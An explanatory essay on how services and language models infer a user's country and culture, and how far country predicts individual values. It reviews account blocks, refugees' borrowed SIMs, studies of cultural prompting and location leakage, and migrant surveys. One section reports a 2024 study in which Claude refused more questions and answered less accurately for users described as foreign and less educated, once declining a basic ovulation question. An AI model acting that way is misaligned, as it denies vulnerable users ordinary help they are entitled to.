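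Similar complaints continued in October 2026, when users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude reported that the company had blocked their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. The complaints don't prove it either, because Russians who passed the check had little reason to post about it. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, so it has a reason to look for users there, but a Russian passport is weak evidence that someone in New Zealand is using Claude from Russia.

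A month earlier, Iranians had reported that Google sometimes rejected numbers with the country code +98 when they tried to open accounts. The News International's *Google restricts new account creation for Iranian users* (2026) presents this as a deliberate block, but occasional failures could also come from a fault in delivering text messages. A deliberate block would affect an Iranian in Hamburg who has kept her old number, but not a man in Tehran who has borrowed a foreign one.

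Blocks based on a user's current location affect different people. Opinio Juris' *The Right to Science Under Siege* (2026) reproduces screenshots taken in Tehran in December 2025, which show a message that Google's Gemini is not supported in the country and a failed connection to Docker, a tool for programmers. Such blocks are hard on scientists in Iran, but they appear to depend on the IP address, in which case they would no longer affect a scientist who moved to Hamburg.

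### Refugees whose numbers belong to someone else

Many refugees have no phone number in their own name. Most governments require operators to check an identity document before activating a SIM, and people who fled without papers, or whose papers the host country doesn't accept, fail the check. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, has pressed governments to accept refugee documents. In 2019, Uganda's regulator let refugees register SIMs with the identity cards and attestation letters the government issues them.

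Bangladesh's regulator, by contrast, ordered operators that year to stop selling SIMs to Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, who could not get the Bangladeshi identity card that registration required. Many used SIMs that Bangladeshis had registered, and some in the camps near the border used SIMs from Myanmar, whose networks reach into Bangladesh.

These workarounds lead to different errors. A borrowed Bangladeshi SIM correctly places a stateless Rohingya woman in Bangladesh, but it is registered to someone else, so a service that checks the registered name would treat her as a Bangladeshi citizen. If she uses a SIM from Myanmar, the number, the SIM, the network and the IP address all point to the country whose army drove her out. Because these signals agree, comparing them would not reveal the error. Only a GPS position would show that she is in Bangladesh.

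Refugees also share phones. If three families use one phone and one account, the service may treat their combined languages, searches and past locations as one person's, and a more elaborate model of that supposed person would not help any of the families.

UNHCR counted 123.2 million forcibly displaced people at the end of 2024, about 60% of them still in their own country. The country code is usually right for people displaced within their country, but their account histories can still mislead. Someone who fled Crimea for Kyiv may have years of logins from a territory under American sanctions. Slack could have closed her account because of those logins under its original rule, but not under its revised one.

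### Which error does more harm?

A service that relies on old signals tends to hold emigrants to the norms of the country they left, while one that relies on present location tends to treat them as natives of their new country. The first error is usually worse where law is concerned, because it can extend a government's censorship to people outside its territory, including some who left because of that censorship. The student in Toronto was given no notice, so she had no chance to object.

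The second error more often produces bad advice. Suppose an Iranian with refugee status in Germany asks an assistant whether he can fly to Tehran to visit his sick father. He could be arrested there, and Germany could withdraw his protection because of the trip. Advice on fares and travel insurance, which might be enough for a German tourist, would leave out both risks. He can correct the assistant in one sentence, but only if he realizes it has made a wrong assumption.

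The old country's laws can also still apply to people who have left. A Ukrainian man of military age in Berlin still has duties under Ukraine's mobilization law, and an American in Istanbul must still file a US tax return. A service that switched entirely to the new country's law would miss these obligations.

Neither country's moral views are a safe default. The widowed mother's daughter may have kept her parents' view of family duty, adopted her neighbours' view or rejected both, and surveys of migrants tend to find values somewhere between those of the two countries. A phone number doesn't show which view she holds, and a more recent login doesn't improve the guess much.

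### When present location is the right signal

Sometimes a user's current location matters more than anything in the account's history. In July 2019 the dating app Tinder introduced a Traveler Alert for gay, bisexual and transgender users who open the app in one of the roughly 70 countries that then criminalized same-sex acts. The app explains the danger and hides the user's profile by default. If users choose to be visible anyway, their profiles don't show their orientation or gender identity until they leave the country.

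When a gay man from Amsterdam lands in Dubai, his phone number, interface language, sign-up country and nearly all his past logins correctly point to the Netherlands, but the police who might arrest him enforce Emirati law. Alerting him to that law doesn't assume that he accepts it or shares the views behind it.

Wrongly placing him in Amsterdam is also much more harmful than wrongly placing him in the Emirates. The Amsterdam mistake may show his profile to someone who intends to blackmail or report him, while the Emirates mistake loses him a few matches until he notices. It therefore makes sense for Tinder to warn him even on fairly weak evidence that he has arrived in the Emirates.

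An IP address may well not provide that evidence, because his phone will probably keep a Dutch one while roaming. A dating app can do better because it usually has permission to read the phone's GPS position, which it needs in order to show people nearby.

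## How do language models react to a language, a stated country or an injected location?

WeChat's filter and Tinder's alert follow rules that a programmer wrote, but a chatbot usually has no rule for how a user's country should change its advice. Its answer to whether a widowed mother should move in with her daughter may still change if the daughter writes in Hindi, says she is from India, or uses an app that adds "India" to the text the model receives. Researchers measure these changes by asking a model the same question many times and varying only the cue. In most of their experiments, naming a country affects the answer more than switching languages does, but neither reliably brings the answer closer to what people in that country believe.

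### Why a model adapts without a rule

A language model generates each piece of its answer based on all the text before it, using patterns learned from text that people wrote in particular places. Advice columns that mention Delhi and joint families differ on average from ones that mention Ohio, so the words "I am from India" make the first kind of advice more likely. A question in Hindi can have a similar effect, since most Hindi text comes from India.

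Later training on people's ratings of answers probably strengthens the tendency, because raters tend to like answers that use details the user has mentioned. A model trained this way may treat a stated country as something the user wants it to consider.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compares English questions that name a culture with questions in the local language that name none. Models did better when the question named the culture, and the version published in 2026 reports gaps of more than 10% in most models tested. But the gap shrank sharply when the researchers put a random word from the culture in front of the local-language question. A passing mention of a mosque might therefore affect a model's answers in much the same way as naming a country.

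Adding certain patterns, called "steering vectors", to a model's internal activity also shifted its answers towards a culture. A vector found with one language or task worked with others. This suggests that models represent the relevant culture in a fairly general way, which a place name, a language or a single word can each trigger. However, naming the culture made the answers more alike and more stereotyped.

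### Ten personal dilemmas

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), the most direct test of advice, put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need support. In another, a family is pressing ahead with an arranged marriage. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

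The prompts came in four versions, which separate the effect of language from that of a stated country. A single added sentence, such as "I am from India," stated the country. The US was the baseline for comparison with nine other countries.

| Prompt | Average score, all three models |
|---|---|
| English, no country stated | 4.23 |
| Local language, no country stated | 3.94 |
| Local language, country stated | 3.74 |
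| English, country stated | 3.71 |

The next table gives each model's effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Negative numbers mean the advice was more collectivist than the baseline, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Local language alone | Stated country alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.75 (−1.42 to −0.18) | −1.21 (−1.86 to −0.72) |
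| GPT-5.4 | −0.32 (−1.00 to 0.28) | −0.61 (−1.28 to −0.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.39 (−1.13 to 0.27) | −0.55 (−1.35 to 0.13) |

The stated country had the larger estimated effect in all three models. The evidence is good for Gemini and weak for Claude, whose intervals both include zero.

Jeripity Venkata also tested whether language still mattered once the prompt named the country. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's difference of 0.09 was not statistically significant. These shifts are small on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither Claude's result (p = 0.017) nor Gemini's (p = 0.034) meets the usual correction for running three tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.0167, so the opposite directions may be due to chance. When the prompt named no country, the local language moved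 all three models towards collectivist advice.

The scores also differed widely between languages, which the averages don't show. Hindi alone lowered the score to 3.15, almost as far as naming India in English did (3.05). Japanese alone lowered it only to 3.90, compared with 3.50 for an English prompt naming Japan. Japanese points to one country even more clearly than Hindi does, so uncertainty about which country was meant can hardly explain the gap. The models apparently gave more weight to a country the user chose to mention. Russian alone gave 4.02, so by this measure the woman in Berlin would get only slightly different advice if she wrote in Russian.

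### How far to trust the dilemma results

The baseline has only 30 answers, ten from each model, and the judges were told each user's country. They might have scored an answer as more collectivist just because they were told the user was Indian. The Nigerian data allow a rough check, because the study treats English as Nigeria's local language and so the Nigerian prompt without a stated country was identical to the American baseline. The judges gave the answers 4.17 when told the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when told the user was American, so knowing the country made little difference there.

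Adding "I am from Nigeria" then lowered the score to about 3.78. This drop of 0.4 points is probably the cleanest estimate of a stated country's effect, because neither the language nor the judges' information changed. Across all nine countries, stating the country in a local-language prompt lowered the score by 0.2 points.

The judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575, so one judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's. No humans scored the answers. Google Translate produced the prompts in other languages, so an odd or overly formal translation could also have changed the advice.

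The study's most striking claim, that the models are on average 0.76 points more individualist than the people of each country, is much less secure. The study treats a country's average on one World Values Survey question as the right answer for every user there. For both marriage dilemmas, for example, the benchmark is a score labelled as attitudes to divorce. Someone who asks whether to refuse an arranged marriage may well hold views that differ from the national average.

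The benchmark's scale is also doubtful. Jeripity Venkata says that 1 and 5 are the ends of the survey's answer scale, yet Japan gets exactly 5.00 on both divorce and religion. A national average can reach the end of a scale only if everyone gives the same extreme answer. More likely, the conversion stretched the scores so that Japan, as the highest country, scored 5. Jeripity Venkata concludes from Japan's results that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded, but on four of the ten dilemmas Japan's benchmark is 5.00, so no advice could have counted as too individualist. The effects of language and stated country don't depend on this benchmark.

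"I am from India" also gives the user's origin but not where they live, so the experiment can't show how a model would advise an Indian who has lived in Berlin for ten years.

### Does language convey a culture by itself?

Both a stated country and the language of a prompt can change the values a model expresses. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that five models leaned by default towards the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and that simple prompts naming a country could reproduce real differences between cultures. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that the same model could express different values when asked a question in Chinese and in English.

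*CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared language with a stated country using 400 questions about feelings, such as how someone would feel if a guest wore black to a wedding. People in the United Arab Emirates, the United States, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico supplied the reference answers. The paper concludes that naming the country conveys culture more reliably than language alone, and cites a gain of 21 percentage points for GPT-4 in Hindi.

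Its tables don't show that gain. GPT-4 scored 41% in Hindi without the country named and 40% with it. Naming the country changed the accuracy of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 in the five languages other than English by between −4 and +7 points, and by about 1.5 points on average. The conclusion may be right, but these results are weak evidence for it.

Accuracy is a poor measure of cultural knowledge here because the German reference answer was "neutral" for 87% of the questions, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored higher on Germany than every model tested. One of the paper's examples is more informative than the accuracy scores. Asked how someone would feel if their parents arranged their marriage without consulting them, GPT-4 predicted anger in all six countries, but a majority of respondents chose anger only in the United States and the Emirates.

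The broadest comparison, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025), supports the same conclusion with firmer evidence. It put 63 questions from two values surveys to ten models in 11 languages. Naming a culture brought the answers closer to those of people in the corresponding country than using its language did. Naming the culture in its own language worked no better than naming it in English. Whatever the prompt, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

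But naming a country can also move a model's answers further from those of people in that country. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, named one of six countries in the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before the user writes anything. Overall, seven of eight models' answers moved closer to survey results from the named countries, while Llama 3.1's moved further away. When the prompt named France, every model's answers were closer to the American survey results than to the French ones.

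### Does speaking a language well bring cultural fit?

A model that writes better Danish does not necessarily represent Danish opinion better. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying a group of random people, then compared the invented opinions with real survey data. In Google's Gemma family, the models with better language skills also matched local opinion better. Across OpenAI's releases from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, this relationship did not hold outside English.

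Poor language skills can also hide what a model knows. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, gave about 80 models two sets of exam questions, one on general subjects and one on local matters in 13 places, in both English and the local language. They measured the effect of the local language on each set and subtracted one from the other:

knowledge gap = (local language − English, on local questions) − (local language − English, on general questions)

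The second bracket measures how much worse the model does in the local language generally. In Telugu and Nepali, for example, models did 1.22 units worse than in English on general questions but only 0.27 units worse on local ones. The difference is a 0.95-unit advantage for the local language, where one unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. The result favoured the local language in 98% of model-place combinations.

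The same pattern could also appear without any deeper link between a language and its culture if the models' training data included the original wording of both sets of questions. The general questions were translated from English, while the local ones were written in the local language and then translated into English. The local questions also began by naming the country in both languages, so the result concerns how well models recall facts once the country is known. It leaves open whether a model infers the country from the language.

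The developer's country may matter too. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 claims from a debating site. The models' values followed those of their developers' countries and largely persisted when the prompt switched between English and Chinese. But Luther and Brown found that the values of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were closest to those of the United States and furthest from those of China. Part of the disagreement may come from method, since Negru and colleagues compared the two groups only on claims where the groups' answers differed, which makes any difference look larger.

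### Location leakage

Many services inject a location that the user never mentioned. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) use the term "location leakage" for cases where a model mentions that place in response to a request unrelated to geography. OpenAI's current rule against using context merely because it is available would forbid most of these mentions.

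Five models received 100 requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, once for each of 193 countries. The user's location appeared in a profile block before the user's message, in the system prompt, or in both. When told that the user was in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B compared time to "a tide in Kiribati". This table shows how often the model named the country.

| Model | Profile block | System prompt | Both |
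|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

How often some models leaked the location depended heavily on where it was placed. Claude leaked it four times as often from the profile block as from the system prompt, perhaps because text next to the user's request looks like part of the request. GPT-5-nano leaked it slightly more often from the system prompt.

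The percentages in the table are a better guide to what users would notice than the increase of up to 793 times that Col and Chan report, which is misleading. The ratio is so large because every model had a leakage rate of 0.04% or less without an injected location. But Col and Chan apparently checked each of these baseline answers for only one of the 193 countries, so even if every answer had named a country at random, only about 0.5% would have counted.

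Col and Chan then kept the profile but replaced the country with the word "Unknown". Llama 3.1-8B still "leaked" in 0.5% to 2.9% of answers, up to 72 times the baseline. They attribute this to the field's location label, which they say prompts the model to write about a place whatever the field contains. Some answers treated the placeholder as a place, with phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown".

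The explanation is plausible, but the figure of 72 comes from comparing counts of the word "Unknown" in this test with counts of country names in the baseline. "Unknown" is also an ordinary word in stories, and the researchers don't report how often Llama used it without a profile. They tested the placeholder only on Llama. One of their system prompts also told the model to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged it to add local detail.

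Col and Chan retrained two models to give the same neutral answer whatever the country, by adjusting a small set of added weights. Leakage barely changed, going from 13.7% to 13.6% for Llama and from 12.8% to 12.9% for Qwen. For now, a service that needs the location only for its own records would do better to keep it out of the text it gives the model.

The study measures leakage by searching for the country's name, so it misses subtler effects and even some obvious ones. A search for "Kyrgyzstan" would not catch an answer that mentions only Bishkek. More importantly, if a profile says "India" and the model therefore urges a daughter to take in her mother, the study counts no leakage unless the answer names India, yet it would count a harmless story set in Mumbai, India. So the leakage rates don't show whether an injected location changes moral advice. Testing that would require running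 dilemmas like Jeripity Venkata's with the country in a hidden profile.

### Users described as Iranian, Chinese or American

Information about a user can also affect whether a model answers factual questions correctly. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 3-8B and that year's Claude Opus multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short user biography. They recorded whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or refused.

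Effects were largest in Claude. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 school-level science questions it answered correctly, averaged over a male and a female version of each biography. Without a biography, it answered 95.6% correctly.

| Described user | Highly educated | Less educated |
|---|---|---|
| American | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Chinese | 95.5% | 83.8% |
| Iranian | 92.1% | 80.0% |

The gap between the American and the Iranian user was 3 points when they were highly educated and 12 points when they were less educated. Nationality made almost no difference to GPT-4's answers to less educated users, which were 93% to 94% correct for all three countries.

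Refusals followed a similar pattern, rising substantially only for users who were both foreign and less educated. Claude refused 10.9% of these users' questions, compared with 3.0% for less educated Americans, 3.8% for highly educated foreigners and 3.6% when there was no biography. In one case, Claude refused to tell a man from a Russian village on what day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, and suggested talking about fishing instead.

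Some of the biographies were caricatures. One began with a man saying in broken English that he came from a "small village in Russia" with "not much school there". Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the results. Real users seldom introduce themselves this way, but a chatbot's memory can collect the same details over many conversations.

No study appears to have directly replicated the 2024 results on current models. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 2% in Zulu. The three models in Jeripity Venkata's study refused none of the 840 requests. Newer models therefore seem to refuse very rarely because of language or nationality alone. But the worst results in 2024 came from nationality combined with little education, and neither of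 the newer studies tested that combination.

### What models know about norms in 90 societies

Adapting to a country helps only if the model can accurately estimate what people there think. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) compared four models with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated the appropriateness of 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as laughing or flirting in various places, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The models estimated the average ratings in each named society.

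All four models made societies look too similar. On average, their estimates varied across societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey results did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the typical scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey averages was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern. Scaling up the estimates to restore the missing differences would therefore mostly enlarge their errors.

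The models did much better on norms about kissing and flirting than on norms about talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in behaviour they consider vulgar, so the training data contain more about those differences. The survey has no scenarios about caring for parents, so it doesn't show how well models do on those norms.

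In a smaller test with 16 societies, using the survey's local language raised the correlations by only 0.04 to 0.12, and the differences between societies remained too small. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, so they were a good test of whether a model could distinguish two countries that share a written language. None of the four models reproduced the difference between them, in English or in Arabic, even though the prompt named the country.

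When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States ranked second. Americans' actual survey answers were a weaker match, with the United States ranking between 4th and 24th in closeness to the models' ratings.

The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of the respondents were students. To check whether the high share of students explained the poor match, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, but the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

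Newer models have replaced all the ones tested in these experiments. Eriksson and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but used GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, among others, to help prepare their paper. The newer models may know more about everyday norms, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5 on both the size and the pattern of the differences. However, its settings gave it less opportunity to reason before answering.

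## If the country is right, are the norms right?

A model could be right about the average opinion in every society and still be wrong about many of its users, because people in the same country disagree with one another. How many depends on how much of the variation in people's values is within countries rather than between them. Researchers have argued about this for decades, partly because so many of them used nationality as a convenient measure of culture.

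### How much people in one country differ

A common estimate is that about 80% of the variation in values lies within countries. One source is Taras, Steel and Kirkman's *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), which combined 558 studies. These studies all measured values on scales compatible with the four that psychologist Geert Hofstede introduced in 1980: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, "masculinity" (putting success and competition above care and quality of life) and unease about uncertain situations. Depending on the scale, 16% to 21% of the variation lay between the 32 countries and regions, and the other 79% to 84% lay within them.

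The 80% figure is therefore accurate, but each data point was the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers. Averaging hides the disagreement within each sample, so individuals may well differ more than the figure suggests. On the other hand, the samples came from different decades, occupations and research designs, and these differences also count as variation within a country.

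Country explains an even smaller share of the variation in data on individuals. Taras and colleagues cite Hofstede's own finding that country accounted for 4.2% of the variation in survey answers, and a later reanalysis in which the share was 1% to 7%. These figures probably understate the country's influence, because a person may answer the same question differently on different days, and the calculation counts that noise as variation within the country.

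The share also depends on the subject. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) calculates it for 243 questions from the World Values Survey, which about 88,000 people in 59 countries answered. These are the averages by topic:

| Topic | Share of variation between countries |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Migration | 17% |
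| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

Country predicts someone's views on sex better than their views on economics, but even views on sex vary more within countries than between them. The importance people attach to family hardly varied by country. However, two people who both call family very important can still disagree about whether a parent should move in, so that doesn't settle what to tell the widowed mother's daughter.

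None of this applies to units or date formats, so a weather page can still show Celsius to everyone in Germany. Taras and colleagues studied values, and they accept that country may be the best stand-in for language and customs.

### Why regions still cluster by nation

Defenders of national comparisons reply that differences between countries are clear when researchers compare groups instead of individuals. Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, averaged the answers from each of 299 regions in 28 countries and used a program to group similar regions. Sub-Saharan Africa was a hard test because colonial powers drew its borders with little regard for local communities. Even so, the program grouped 58 of 64 African regions with others from their own country.

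Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, objects that comparing administrative regions can hide important differences. If two ethnic groups are spread evenly over two regions, both regions will match the national average however much the groups disagree. Minkov and Hofstede also chose their 26 questions by trial and error, which may have favoured questions that separate countries neatly.

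Van Pinxteren repeated the analysis with ethnic and language groups in a different survey, the Afrobarometer, and found that 126 of 187 groups (67%) clustered with others from their country. All nine groups in Botswana did, while Zambia's four groups fell into four different clusters and Uganda's 14 were scattered even more widely. The Afrobarometer's questions are mainly about democracy and governance, and people in one country are judging the same government, so the questions may have made countries look more uniform than they are.

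In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) make the most general case for treating nations as cultural units. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that keeps individuals and subcultures in orbit around a centre. In World Values Survey data, nations accounted for most of the variation between towns and between regions, and ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explained very little more.

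Both camps can be right, because averaging people's scores raises the share of variation that country explains. Suppose country accounts for 20 units of the variation in individuals' scores, and differences between people in the same country account for the other 80. A researcher surveys 100 people in each of many towns and compares the towns' averages. If towns in the same country don't differ systematically, averaging divides the 80 units by 100 and leaves 0.8, while the 20 units between countries remain. Country then accounts for 20 ÷ 20.8, or 96%, of the variation between town averages, compared with 20% of the variation between individuals.

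By the same arithmetic, a reliable difference between countries can be a poor guide to individuals. Suppose two countries' average scores differ by half a standard deviation, where the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores vary within each country. With 1,000 respondents in each, chance would almost never produce such a gap. But if scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring country will outscore a random person from the other only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the averages were equal.

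Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, treat comparing societies and comparing individuals as separate traditions with different goals. An assistant advising a daughter about her mother needs to know about individuals, and national averages help little with that, even though they sort regions well.

### Would a smaller group work better?

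The arithmetic explains only part of the disagreement. Taras and colleagues also worked with averages, yet country explained only about a fifth of the variation in their data. One likely reason is that averaging across a town cancels out the differences between lawyers and builders, while averaging lawyers alone preserves what sets them apart. In their data, seven broad occupations explained about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power, far more than 32 countries did. They suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to a Shanghai lawyer's than to those of a builder a few blocks away.

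Some of their other results are harder to interpret. Grouping samples by the economic freedom of their country also captured about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power. But economic freedom is a property of a country at a given time, so grouping by it should capture more variation than grouping by country only if economic freedom changed a lot over the years or the two calculations used different samples. Akaliyski and colleagues found that social and demographic categories added almost nothing to nationality, so it remains doubtful that occupation is generally a better guide than country.

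Ethnic groups have much the same weakness as countries. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, found across 76 countries that ethnicity helps predict values, but that values vary more within ethnic groups than between them. Two of them later divided Americans in 11 ways, including by religion, income, region and education. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Cultural Divide* (2018), the differences between groups were "extremely small". A service that replaced "American" with "Southern Baptist" would therefore gain some accuracy on a few religious questions but little on most others.

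In *Endogenous Partitions*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) sorted people into groups by their survey answers, without using identity labels. These groups are closer to normative communities in the sense of people who accept the same norms. However, a service would need to know a user's opinions to assign her to such a group, and it was guessing her group in order to learn her opinions.

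A language model makes another mistake if it exaggerates how much a country's people agree. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) had ten models answer World Values Survey questions on behalf of ten countries. On religion, the models' shared answer matched the population's on 80% to 100% of questions, but the models' answers agreed with each other more than people's answers did. On ethical values, they agreed less. The experiment compares different models and prompts, so it doesn't show whether any one model would tell a user that her compatriots are divided. It also used old models, such as GPT-4o.

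### What migrants believe

Migrants are the obvious case in which a national average could mislead. Norris and Inglehart (2012), in *Muslim Integration into Western Cultures*, asked whether migrants keep the values of their old country or adopt those of the new one. They used surveys from 1981 to 2007 in 20 mainly Muslim countries and 22 Western ones, and concluded that Muslim migrants' values fall roughly midway between the two.

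An earlier version of the article, a 2009 working paper by Inglehart and Norris, gives the averages on four scales from 0 to 100. The last column shows the share of the gap between the first two groups that the Muslims in Western countries had crossed.

| Values | Muslims in mainly Muslim countries | Christians in Western countries | Muslims in Western countries | Share of gap crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
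| Religiosity | 82.5 | 60.4 | 75.5 | 32% |
| Support for democracy | 70.8 | 81.3 | 75.4 | 44% |
| Acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality | 23.6 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 50% |
| Gender equality | 57.0 | 82.2 | 75.3 | 73% |

"Midway" is thus a fair summary of the four scales together but a poor description of two. Muslims in the West were much closer to their Christian neighbours than to Muslims elsewhere on gender equality, but much closer to Muslims elsewhere on religiosity.

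The comparison also has weaknesses. Inglehart and Norris think people who already sympathized with Western values were probably more inclined to move to the West. If so, part of the difference existed before anyone left. The surveys identified people by religion, so the "migrants" can include Muslims born in the West. The starting point is an average over countries as different as Mali and Indonesia, so it may be wrong for a family from Turkey.

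A halfway average doesn't mean that the typical migrant holds halfway views. If half of a group kept their parents' values and half adopted their neighbours', the average would fall in the middle even though nobody held halfway views.

Newer research suggests that the pattern depends on which value is measured. *Liberal democratic values among immigrants in Europe* (Gülzau, Helbling and Morgenstern, 2025) used a 30-country survey and a separate German survey designed to reach migrants. Non-migrants, migrants from more democratic countries and migrants from less democratic ones all strongly supported free elections, courts, free speech and protection for minorities, so there was little room for migrants to hold an intermediate position. Years spent in a less democratic country lowered support and years in a democratic one raised it, but both effects were small.

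Immigrants' views can also fall outside the range between the values of their old country and those of their new one. Gonnot and lo Polito (2023), in *Cultural Transmission and Political Attitudes*, compared immigrants in Western Europe with natives of similar social and economic background. The immigrants supported redistribution just as much, were more conservative about gay rights and were more liberal on the other three issues. They seemed to adopt natives' views on immigration policy and political trust, but not on redistribution.

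*Integration gaps persist despite immigrants' value assimilation* (2025), based on 261,830 people in 27 EU countries, reports that immigrants' values tend to move closer to those of natives the longer they live in a country. But sharing natives' values only weakly predicted whether immigrants had work, an active social life or a role in politics. So a German employer and German friends in a user's account are weak evidence that she also shares German views on family.

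The same article describes Nancy Holten, who moved from the Netherlands to Switzerland as a child. She had lived there for some thirty years, spoke fluent Swiss German and had raised two children there, but she campaigned against cowbells, hunting and piglet racing. Her application for citizenship failed twice because her neighbours thought she had not integrated. A service that inferred her norms from her location and language would have correctly placed her in Switzerland but misjudged her view of Swiss traditions.

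The midpoint between the two countries' averages would describe a group of migrants somewhat better than either average, but it could still be wrong for most of them.

### A local address in the United Arab Emirates

In most countries migrants are a minority, so a service that ignores them misjudges relatively few people, but in the United Arab Emirates they are the majority. The United Nations estimated that 8.2 million migrants lived there in 2024, about 74% of a population of some 11 million. The country's own statistics office put citizens at only 11.5% of the population in 2010. Citizens therefore probably make up between 12% and 26% of residents.

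Suppose a service looks up an Emirati IP address and applies the norms of Emirati citizens. For residents who don't use a VPN, the country guess will be right about 99% of the time. If all citizens and no foreigners live by those norms, the norms will be right for only 12% to 26% of residents. A more realistic assumption is that 90% of citizens and 10% of foreigners do:

share with the right norms = 0.9 × share of citizens + 0.1 × share of foreigners

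This gives 20% with the lower estimate of citizens and 31% with the higher one. Even with an almost perfect country guess, the service would be wrong for at least two in three residents.

Guessing that a user in the UAE belongs to the largest foreign community, Indians, would not help much. Indians probably outnumber Emiratis, but they are a minority of residents, and they include Hindus, Muslims and Christians from states with different languages and customs.

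The address is much better evidence about law, but some Emirati law differs from person to person. Since February 2023 a separate federal law has covered marriage and divorce among non-Muslims, and foreigners can ask for their home country's law to apply instead. To advise a resident on divorce, an assistant would need to know her religion and nationality as well as her location.

### How to combine the Berlin signals

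Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a base rate, such as the share of citizens, with the evidence of a signal. For a hypothesis H and a signal S:

P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) ÷ P(S)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the service reads the signal. P(S | H) is how often people who fit the hypothesis produce the signal, and P(S) is how often users in general do. The result, P(H | S), is the probability of the hypothesis after the service reads the signal.

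A second signal, T, requires one more factor, P(T | H, S), which is how often T occurs among people who fit the hypothesis and produced S. The simpler P(T | H) can replace it only if the two signals are independent among people who fit the hypothesis.

The woman in Berlin shows how much this can matter. The numbers below are invented. A service has a million users: 500,000 in Germany, 100,000 in Ukraine and 400,000 in Russia. It keeps only the users who match her German IP address, then her Ukrainian phone number, then her Russian-language menus. The percentages show the share that remains at each step.

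| Users who match | Germany | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| German IP address | 475,000 (95%) | 3,000 (3%) | 20,000 (5%) |
| Ukrainian number as well | 4,750 (1%) | 2,850 (95%) | 100 (0.5%) |
| Russian menus as well, treated as independent | 95 (2%) | 855 (30%) | 95 (95%) |
| Russian menus as well, calculated correctly | 1,425 (30%) | 855 (30%) | 95 (95%) |

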